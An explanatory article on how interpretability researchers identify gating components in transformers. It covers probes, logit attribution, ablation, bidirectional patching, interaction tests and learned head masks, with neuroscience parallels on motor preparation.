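# Finding the components that decide whether a neural network acts on what it represents

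## What it means for a component to gate an output

An artificial neural network consists of many simple numerical units, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. They often find that a network represents something (a word, a plan, the harmfulness of a request) that leaves no trace in its output. One possible explanation is a gate, which is a component whose state changes how much another signal affects the output.

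A network's output alone does not show whether information is absent or withheld. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, describes 128 Chinese-language outputs from four language models, collected for work on political censorship. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its outputs and accurate answers in 3%, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. The sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that Qwen did not represent something that GLM did. Frank tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers its units take on as it runs). In all four models, the probe identified politically sensitive prompts with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy, even on categories of topic absent from its training. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations,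 but not whether the network uses it.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out what is now the usual description of what happens next. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this stream, which does no processing itself, and adds its own output to it.

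A layer has an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. A head compares the current position with every position up to and including it, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward") block works on one position at a time and contains neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, using its own weights, and passes it through a non-linear function such as ReLU, max(0, x). It then writes a fixed vector into the stream in proportion to the result. Researchers also use the term "features" for directions or learned units in a network's activations that respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text.

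After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With only two candidates, "Yes" at a logit of 2 and "No" at 0, "Yes" would get 88%. Since the layers only ever add to the stream, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write a logit as a sum of contributions:

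logit(w) = x·u + Σ a·u + Σ m·u

Here u is the unembedding column for token w, x is the starting vector of the current token, the first sum runs over the outputs a of all attention heads, and the second over the outputs m of all MLP blocks. Because the score is a sum, we can ask how much one head adds to the score of one token. The formula leaves out a normalisation step and, more importantly here, doesn't show that a head can also change the output by changing what later heads and neurons do.

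What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in neurons and attention heads that read information from the stream and write back its negative. They thought this mainly served to free up space, but noted that some of these components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would make them gates.

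### Carriers, inhibitors, gates and delays

An output carrier is a component whose own contribution directly raises the score of the output in question, so that its term in the sum above is positive. An inhibitor is any component that lowers an output's score, whether or not it depends on a particular signal. A gate has to do more than move the score. Call the signal s, the component's state g and the output y. Give s and g each a low and a high value, and record y for all four combinations. The component gates s if

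y(high s, high g) − y(low s, high g) ≠ y(high s, low g) − y(low s, low g).

If raising s adds the same amount to the output in both states, the component may be a powerful inhibitor and still gate nothing.

A network delays a signal when the signal is present at one stage of the computation but begins to affect the output only at a later stage, which may be a later layer or a later token. A gate that opens late produces a delay, but other mechanisms can too.

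Additive inhibition subtracts a fixed amount b from the signal s, giving y = s − b, while multiplicative gating scales the signal by a factor g, giving y = g × s.

| Signal s | No inhibition | Additive, b = 3 | Multiplicative, g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The two mechanisms give the same output at s = 4, so a measurement there alone can't distinguish them. Raising the signal from 4 to 8 adds 4 to the output under subtraction, as it does with no inhibition, but adds only 1 under multiplication. At s = 0, subtraction still lowers the output although there is no signal to hold back, while multiplication has no effect.

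Neuroscientists make the same distinction. In *Subtractive, divisive and non-monotonic gain control in feedforward nets linearized by noise* (2014), *subtractive* control shifts a neuron's input–output curve along the input axis, and *divisive* control scales its slope. *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways* (2023) combines both in one formula, y = σ(g·wx + b), where wx is the weighted input, σ is the neuron's non-linear function, g mainly sets the slope, and b sets only the threshold. *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses* (2026) measures both effects by plotting neurons' responses when activity in a second brain area was high against their responses when it was low, and fitting a straight line. The line's offset gives the additive effect, and its slope gives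 the multiplicative one.

A real component need not be purely subtractive or purely divisive. *Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* (2025) recounts how neuroscientists debated which of two classes of inhibitory neuron subtracts and which divides, until experiments in the auditory cortex found both effects from both classes. There is a mathematical reason to expect similar ambiguity in artificial networks, because a threshold can turn subtraction into gating. If the output is y = max(0, s − b), raising s from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2 when b = 0 but changes nothing when b = 3, so the subtraction gates weak signals. Choosing between tokens has the same effect as a threshold. If the logit for "No" starts 3 above the logit for "Yes", a signal that adds 2 to "Yes" leaves the top answer unchanged, and a signal that adds 5 reverses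 it. The lead is simply added at the logits but acts as a gate on the answer, so a claim that a component is a gate is incomplete unless it specifies where the researcher measured the output.

### Blocking, enabling and releasing

Papers on language models use "gate" for components with opposite effects. A blocking gate prevents the output while the gate is active, and an enabling gate lets the output through when it becomes active.

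Two papers on the same phenomenon use "gate" in opposite senses. Both study models that sometimes report when an experimenter has added a vector for some concept, such as bread, to their internal activations. In Macar and colleagues (2026), *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the gates are features that block such reports by promoting a default "No" when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought. They are most active when there is no injection, and their activity must drop before the model answers "Yes". Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models which of ten positions had received the vector, with "none" as an option. Their "gate heads" are attention heads that enable reports, since copying their outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one makes the model more likely to name a position. Frank's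 definition, an upstream component "whose state influences whether a downstream cascade begins", would cover both kinds, though the component Frank found in models that refuse requests enables refusal.

Ablating a component, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with an average, should raise the output if the component blocks it and lower the output if the component enables it. Reporting only that ablating a gate changed the answer is therefore of little use, because it leaves out the direction of the change.

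An output held back by a blocking gate can also be released indirectly, by suppressing the gate. This is called disinhibition. *Preserving inhibition with a disinhibitory microcircuit in the retina* (2020) describes the brain's basic circuit for this as a chain of two inhibitory neurons followed by an excitatory one. When the first inhibitory neuron is active, it suppresses the second, which then stops inhibiting the excitatory neuron. *Local and long-range GABAergic circuits in hippocampal area CA1* (2023) calls the effect "inhibition of inhibition".

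With y = max(0, s − b) as before, a signal of s = 4 and a blocker of b = 6 give an output of 0. If another component d suppresses the blocker, so that b = 6 − d, then raising d to 6 removes the blocker and the output rises to 4. If the signal is 0, the output stays at 0 even when d = 6, because d contributes nothing of its own. By the definitions above, d is an enabling gate that works through a blocking one, so a single circuit can contain both. The circuit that Macar and colleagues describe has this form, with many early features that respond to the injected vector and suppress the "No" features. They call these early features "evidence carriers", which could mislead here because the features disinhibit and need not be output carriers.

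### Withholding without a gate

A network can represent information that doesn't affect its output even when no component blocks it. Suppose the network's activity has two coordinates and the output is their weighted sum, with weights (1, 0). Then the activities (2, 0) and (2, 5) both give an output of 2, because the second coordinate has zero weight. The second coordinate is an output-null direction, a direction in activation space along which activity can change without directly changing the output.

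A signal stored as (0, 5) produces an output of 0 because the readout uses only the first coordinate, not because anything suppresses the signal. A probe would still find the 5 easily. If later processing rotates the activity by a quarter turn, (0, 5) becomes (5, 0) and the output rises to 5. Halfway through the turn, the output would be about 3.5.

The general version uses a readout matrix B. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (2018) gives an example in which ten numbers summarising neural activity drive a cursor in two dimensions. Two of the ten dimensions determine the cursor's velocity, and the other eight make up the null space of B, so B(x + y) = Bx for any x and any y in that space. Neuroscientists have proposed that monkey motor cortex uses null-space directions to prepare an arm movement without starting it. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution*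 (2013) presents this idea as an alternative to inhibitory gate neurons, while Lebedev (2017) questions the hypothesis in *Cortical activity in the null space*.

In a transformer, each logit has many null directions, since its column of the unembedding reads only one direction of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding as a whole mostly interacts with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for passing information between layers. Null directions are not completely null, because the normalisation step before the unembedding divides the whole vector by its size. A lot of activity in a null direction can therefore shrink every logit at once.

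A later layer can rotate a signal out of a null direction so that it affects the output. If the same layer always does this, the signal is delayed but not gated. If the rotation happens only when some other signal is present, the component that performs it is an enabling gate.

### Gates by design

Engineers have built gates into networks for decades. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced a network, the LSTM, with memory cells that can hold a number over more than a thousand time steps. A cell that holds a number for that long creates a difficulty. The weight from the cell to some other unit has to pass the memory on when it is relevant and keep it from disturbing that unit when it is not, and training pulls the one weight both ways. Their output gate removes the conflict:

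cell output = gate × h(s)

where s is the stored state and h a function that keeps it within bounds. The gate is itself a unit that computes its value from the current state of the network. With h(s) at 0.9 and the gate at 0.01, the rest of the network receives 0.009, and the stored state stays intact for later use. A system that holds information and does not act on it could hardly be simpler.

Current language models contain a relative of this device in their MLP blocks. A gated linear unit, as Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, defines it, multiplies two linear functions of the same input after passing one of them through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

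GLU(x) = σ(xW) × xV

With bias terms omitted, if xV is 10, the unit outputs 9.8 when xW is 4 and 0.18 when xW is −4. The SwiGLU variant, which replaces the sigmoid with a function that has no upper limit, has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Every neuron in these models' MLP blocks therefore has a gate in its formula, so the presence of a gate is not evidence that the model withholds anything.

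Attention weights are also multipliers. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, the transformed copies it collects from other positions, and a weight near zero removes almost all of a position's contribution. However, softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head can shift weight between positions but cannot set every weight to zero. Suppose three positions are all irrelevant and the head scores each of them −10. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so each position gets a weight of one third, just as it would if all three scores were +10.

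Trained models get around this with an attention sink, which acts as a blocking gate although nobody designed it as one. The head places its unwanted weight on a fixed position, usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero after training. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the head's output is then roughly the average over the other positions times (1 − the weight on the sink). A head with 95% of its attention on the sink therefore writes at about 5% strength.

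Some tasks require a softmax model to use an attention sink, a token that receives most of the attention when the output should be zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a task in which the network must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put almost all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. If it put substantial attention on ordinary tokens there, it would have to shrink their value vectors to nearly nothing to keep the output at zero, and then it could not output their average when the trigger appeared. For deeper networks, the paper proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task without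 a sink because its weights don't have to sum to one. The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo cites a similar head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

Designers can also let a head output almost nothing. The simplest way is to add a term, exp(b), to the denominator of the softmax, where each head learns its own b. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, describes this as a phantom position with a value of zero, and notes that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses it. If Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores, each weight changes from exp(s)/Z to exp(s)/(Z + exp(b)), which is the old weight times Z/(Z + exp(b)). That factor equals σ(log Z − b). *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the extra term is therefore exactly a sigmoid gate on the whole head. With b = 0, the three scores of −10 now give a gate of about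 0.0001. If one of them were 5, the gate would be 0.993.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added an explicit gate instead, multiplying each head's output by a sigmoid computed from the current token. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, which suggests that the sink had been serving as a gate. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the multiplicative gate cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761, while an additive version cut it only to 5.821. They conclude that multiplication is better, but the two versions also used different activation functions. When they gave the multiplicative gate the same function as the additive one, its perplexity was 5.822, though it still did better on three of four benchmarks. The evidence for multiplication is therefore weaker than the first comparison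 suggests.

### Gates that training creates

When engineers build a gate into a network's architecture, they know where it is and which numbers it multiplies, but not what it will do after training. No one designs the gates that control whether a model refuses a request or admits ignorance. Those gates form from attention heads and neurons during training, so researchers have to find them.

Researchers cannot assume that the component that gates an output will be a single neuron, head or layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that networks do not divide naturally into these parts, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

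A gate may also add little to the output directly. The attention head that Frank identifies as the gate for refusal in the model Qwen3-8B accounts for less than 1% of the direct contribution to the refusal score, and later heads and MLP blocks supply most of the rest. Direct logit attribution ranks components by how much they directly add to a logit, so it is good for finding carriers but tends to miss a gate like this one. To find such a gate, a researcher has to change the component's state, for instance by replacing its activation with one from another run (activation patching), and check whether the signal's effect on the output changes.

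## How researchers test for a gate

A toy gate makes it easier to compare the tests. A signal s is either present (1) or absent (0), a gate g is either active (1) or inactive (0), and the output is

y = s(1 − g).

Suppose also that g adds nothing to the output itself. A third component, C, reads s and g and writes y. There are four possible states:

| Signal s | Gate g | Output y | Output with the gate removed | Effect of removal |
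|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the gate means setting g to 0, which changes the output only when both the signal and the gate are present. Each of the usual tests measures part of this table, and most measure too little to distinguish a gate from something else.

### Probes

A linear probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and w and b are learned from labelled examples. When s and g are both 1, a probe for s would find the signal even though the output is 0, so probes are good for finding cases where a model may be withholding something. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe would also find a signal the network never reads, such as information left over from earlier processing. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the signal is absent either, because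 the probe may be too simple to extract it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to which activations affected the answer of a vision transformer trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes read the count from the activations at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations between images with different counts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, but swapping the activations could change the answer from 1 to 2.

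Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the parts that make the probe work may not be the parts the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split it into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features made the top 16 in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. The gap shrank to 10.5% against 5.9% when they repeated the test over five resamplings of the data. Their selection method also explains part of the gap, since they chose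 the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution computes a single component's term in the sum that makes up the logit of a token w. With the normalisation step included, the formula is:

DLA(c, w) = (c ⊙ γ)·u / r

Here c is the component's output, u is the unembedding column for w, r is the root-mean-square size of the final residual stream, γ is a learned scale for each dimension, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold r at its value from the actual run. This makes the formula linear in c, so the contributions still sum to the logit. To compare two answers, researchers replace u with the difference between the answers' unembedding columns. They can also divide a head's attribution among the positions it read from, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies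 at Inference Time* (2026) does to separate the influence of different parts of a prompt.

In the toy network, C's attribution equals y, and g's is 0 in all four states, because direct attribution misses indirect effects, as Sharkey and colleagues note. If a component acts mainly through others, multiplying its output by the unembedding measures a side effect. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that researchers often mistake this side effect for the component's function. Many components also matter because they determine where later heads attend, which the formula leaves out. The refusal gate that Frank found ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct attribution.

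### Ablation

Ablating g in the toy network raises the output by 1 when signal and gate are both present, and has no effect in the other three states. If both are present on 10% of prompts, the average effect is 0.1. Ablating a plain inhibitor that subtracts 0.1 on every prompt would give the same average, so researchers need to look at the effect on each prompt.

The replacement value matters as well. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a component's average activation slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning to the network. For a gate the average can be worse. If we replace g with its mean ḡ, the average change in the output is

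E[s(1 − ḡ)] − E[s(1 − g)] = E[sg] − E[s]ḡ,

which is the covariance of signal and gate. If the four states are equally common, zero ablation has an average effect of 0.25 and mean ablation has an average effect of exactly 0. Mean ablation half-opens the gate where it was closed and half-closes it where it was open, and the two changes cancel.

Ablation also needs controls, since removing almost any component does some damage. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected the five heads, out of 144, that mattered most for a copying task. On new prompts, ablating them had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. These heads clearly matter, but it is less clear that they matter for copying in particular. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic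 by 0.139 nats, which is within the range of −0.130 to 0.163 that contained 90% of the random draws.

Researchers can search for a gate by ablating heads one at a time. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) did this in vision-language models, where spatial information about an object does not always reach the answer. In InternVL3-8B, zeroing one head let more of that information reach the answer; recovery was 0.063, above the threshold of 0.03. In LLaVA, no single head stood out, and the paper concludes that the gating there is distributed. That may be right, but the same null result would follow if two heads each blocked the output completely. For example, if y = s(1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) and both gates equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves y at 0.

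### Patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another prompt, so it changes only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, but not those that only detect that the text is English. Researchers can also patch a single direction instead of a component's whole output, though this sometimes produces misleading effects through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

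The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the "corrupted" prompt does not. Noising puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give opposite answers. Suppose the clean prompt has s = 1 and g = 0, so the output is 1, and the corrupted prompt has s = 0 and g = 1, so the output is 0. Noising s gives the state (0, 0) and noising g gives (1, 1), and the output falls to 0 both times. Denoising s gives (1, 1) and denoising g gives (0, 0), and the output stays at 0 both times. A researcher who only denoised would conclude that neither component mattered. The choice of prompts is just as important. Patching finds the gate in either direction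 if both prompts contain the signal and only g differs, but it finds nothing if neither prompt contains the signal.

The toy gate is an AND circuit, because the output requires the signal to be present and the gate to be off. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the pattern is reversed in an OR circuit, where either of two components is enough. Denoising either component restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect because the other still works.

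Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added a third type, the ADDER, in which components contribute independently. They illustrate the three types with a one-layer transformer whose two heads each write 1 (in the ADDER, the second writes 1.5). With x as the sum of what the heads write, the outputs are:

| Heads left on | AND: max(0, x − 1) | OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | ADDER: max(0, x) |
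|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and removes one head, which changes the AND and ADDER outputs but not the OR output. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one head, which changes the OR and ADDER outputs but not the AND output. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates. Most automated methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates.

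This suggests a way to sort connections between components. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, with a task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. The results matched the definitions of the three gates. Removing two connections of a supposed AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, removing one connection of a supposed OR gate did little damage, and removing a second connection of a supposed ADDER gate added substantially to the damage. However, the sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like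 AND connections, so Chen and colleagues keep the numbers equal, by convention and not from a derivation.

Patching components one at a time can miss combinations. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore patches sets of heads together and scores each set in both directions.

### Knocking out a candidate and measuring what follows

If a gate acts through later components, removing it should change what they contribute. To measure this change, McGrath and colleagues introduced a procedure in which they ablated one layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured the direct attribution of every later layer again. In the toy network with s = 1 and g = 1, ablating g raises C's attribution from 0 to 1, while g's own attribution is 0 before and after, so g's whole effect must pass through C. Results can be harder to interpret in real models, because later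 layers sometimes compensate for the missing one (self-repair).

Frank used this test on candidate refusal gates in three models. Knocking out the candidate reduced the contribution of five of six later heads in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. The heads were few and preselected, but attribution alone can't provide this kind of evidence.

Patching is gentler than a knockout because it uses activations that the model really produces. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the outputs of heads that detect harmful content between harmful and neutral prompts, and measured how much a later group of heads contributed to refusal. In five of six models, inserting the neutral output into the harmful run closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between the two runs, and the reverse swap closed 39.4% to 70.6%. A knockout can also rule out a shared upstream cause, although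 the paper argues that the swap was needed for this, because removing the detection heads leaves everything upstream of them unchanged.

Path patching is even more specific, because the replaced activation reaches only one chosen component. In the toy network, patching g's path to C would have the full effect, while patching g's direct path to the output would have none.

### The two-by-two test

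The most direct test applies the definition of a gate as a component that changes a signal's effect. A researcher sets signal and gate independently and computes

I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀,

where the first subscript is the signal and the second is the gate. The toy gate gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, and an enabling gate, y = sg, gives +1. An additive inhibitor, y = s − bg, gives (1 − b) − 1 + b + 0 = 0, no matter how large b is.

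A non-zero I is not enough to identify a blocking gate. The OR circuit in the table above also gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, although neither of its components blocks anything. The formula is symmetric in s and g, so it can't show which is the gate. Researchers should therefore report all four outputs, not only I.

The value of I also depends on where the researcher measures the output, since the final choice between tokens acts as a threshold. Suppose that "No" has a fixed logit of 2, that a signal adds 3 to the logit of "Yes", and that an inhibitor subtracts 3 from it:

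| Signal | Inhibitor | "Yes" logit minus "No" logit | Probability of "Yes" | Answer is "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| **Interaction I** | | **0** | **−0.50** | **−1** |

The last column is identical to the toy gate's output, even though the inhibitor only subtracts. Researchers should therefore measure logits as well as answers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for most patching experiments, and note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that a patch can improve the logit difference just by damaging the model, if the damage lowers the wrong answer's logit, so each logit is worth checking separately.

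Noising and denoising together already supply the four runs that the test needs. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where the interaction is between the patched component and everything else that differs between the two prompts. One head in GPT-2 small, which copies the correct name in the indirect object task, has a denoising effect of 2.575, an interaction of −2.281 and a noising effect of only 0.294. It looks very important in one direction and almost unimportant in the other. By the same equation, the unequal percentages in *From Detection to Refusal* imply a negative interaction in all five models, which suggests that the detection heads are partly redundant with other components.

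Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show that the interaction grows with the change in the component, the change in the rest of the model, and the curvature of the output as a function of the two. If the effects simply add, the interaction is zero. If the prompts are nearly identical, it will be small even if the component is a gate. The rankings of heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word, but only 0.10 on a number-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. The researchers also examined 129 small benchmark transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. In 99 of them the interaction was practically zero everywhere, so success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a method can find gates.

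To test a particular signal against a particular gate, a researcher has to control both at once. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* why patching one site at a time generally isn't enough. When the signal changes, a gate downstream of it recomputes its value. If the gate g always switched on together with the signal s, changing s alone would produce only the (s, g) pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the output would be 0 in both cases.

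Kadu and colleagues ran all four combinations on two groups of heads from the indirect object task. "S-Inhibition" heads make "Name Mover" heads attend less to the repeated name, and the Name Movers copy the other name to the output. In the median run the interaction was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, so the two outputs combined almost additively. A repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, but the comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the controls' interactions were too close to numerical noise. S-Inhibition heads could still be gates, because they are supposed to work by changing the Name Mover's output, which the experiment held fixed. Holding C fixed in the toy network would likewise hide the gate completely.

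Gradient-based shortcuts have a related weakness. The gradient of s(1 − g) is 1 − g with respect to s and −s with respect to g. Both are zero at s = 0 and g = 1, although changing s to 1 and g to 0 together raises the output to 1. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by making one change, then recomputing the gradients.

### Learned masks and Causal Head Gating

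Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, since even 100 heads have about 10³⁰ subsets. Researchers can instead learn a mask, which gives each head a coefficient, by adjusting all the coefficients together with gradient descent. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a coefficient G between 0 and 1 and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The researchers add these "gates" to measure the heads, and a head with a low coefficient need not be a gate in the model.

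They choose the coefficients to minimise

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G).

The first term is small when the model predicts the correct text y for each prompt x. The second, in which σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid, pushes every coefficient towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative. They limit this push so that it mainly affects heads that make little difference to the task. After a first fit with λ = 0, they fit twice more from the same starting point, once under pressure to keep heads (G⁺) and once under pressure to remove them (G⁻). The two results sort the heads into three classes:

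| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Performance if ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | Unchanged |

A head with G⁺ = 0.98 and G⁻ = 0.03, for example, has an irrelevance score of 0.95.

The toy gate would be classed as interfering on a task that rewards a high output and as facilitating on one that rewards withholding it. An additive inhibitor would be classed the same way, because a single coefficient for a whole dataset can't show whether a head's effect depends on a signal. One advantage over ablating heads one at a time is that the method can turn off two redundant blockers together.

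Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using datasets for mathematics, syntax and common sense, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. Switching off heads in order of their scores lowered performance when the heads were facilitating, raised it when they were interfering and barely changed it when they were irrelevant. This check is fairly weak because they ran it on the same masked network that had produced the scores. Heads scoring at least 0.5 counted as facilitating, and these made up 52.6% of heads in mathematics, 25.6% in syntax and 27.4% in common sense. Most heads were irrelevant to syntax and common sense.

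The classes varied a lot between seeds, so a label from a single fit is not reliable. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, but few stayed in the same class in every fit. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 1.5% of heads were always facilitating in syntax, and between 18.3% and 38.3% in mathematics. At most 1.3% were always interfering in any model or task. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. OR circuits would produce this pattern, since Chen and colleagues found that a learned mask fitted by noising keeps only one branch of an OR gate, and that the mask's starting values determine which one.

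The scores agree reasonably well with patching results. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads that patching had linked to recognising a task from examples or to abstract reasoning about symbols had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) has since applied the same classes to heads involved in confident errors.

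A contrastive version fits one mask to preserve performance on one form of a task while destroying it on another. Nam and colleagues used six simple word tasks, such as giving a word's plural, and presented each through either ten examples or a written instruction. They fitted the mask on five tasks and tested it on the sixth. A mask fitted to preserve performance with examples reduced accuracy on plurals from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The opposite mask reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, but it also reduced accuracy with instructions, which it was meant to preserve, to 21%. The heads for the two formats therefore seem only partly separate, and how much they overlap depends on the task.

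## Plans held before they are carried out

When an animal or a network prepares an action, it represents the action for some time without carrying it out. Preparation is therefore a good place to look for gates, because the plan, the wait and the release happen at different times and researchers can measure each one.

### Preparing a reach without moving

In a delayed-reach task, a monkey sees where to reach but must hold still until a go cue. Neurons in its motor cortex are active during the wait, in patterns that depend on the planned reach, yet its muscles stay inactive. The standard explanation used to be that this preparatory activity was a weaker version of the activity that drives movement and stayed below the threshold for triggering it.

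Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed a different explanation, that changes in activity during preparation cancel out in the combined signal to the muscles. They found this cancelling in recordings from the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, which sends signals to it, while monkeys prepared straight and curved reaches. If two neurons excite a muscle equally, for example, one can fire ten more spikes per second while the other fires ten fewer, and the muscle's input stays the same. Changes that cancel in this way are said to lie in output-null directions. Similar cancelling between the two areas largely explained why preparatory activity was weaker in the primary motor cortex.

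To find such directions, researchers have to estimate how muscle activity depends on cortical activity. They commonly fit a readout matrix W to recordings of neurons (n) and muscles (m), so that m = Wn. The directions at right angles to the null space of W are called output-potent. In the brain–computer interface experiment in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, the experimenters chose W, so they knew the null directions exactly. For real muscles, W is an estimate, and a direction that it classifies as null may still affect the muscles if the true relationship is non-linear or changes between waiting and moving.

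These experiments are fairly small. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (2016), two monkeys reached for one of eight targets after waiting up to a second, and the researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other. The basic finding has still held up well. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review by Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, describes activity during preparation and movement as nearly orthogonal. Separate directions would also let an animal prepare one movement while making another. *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task* (2019) investigated this in monkeys that had to change a reach at the last moment.

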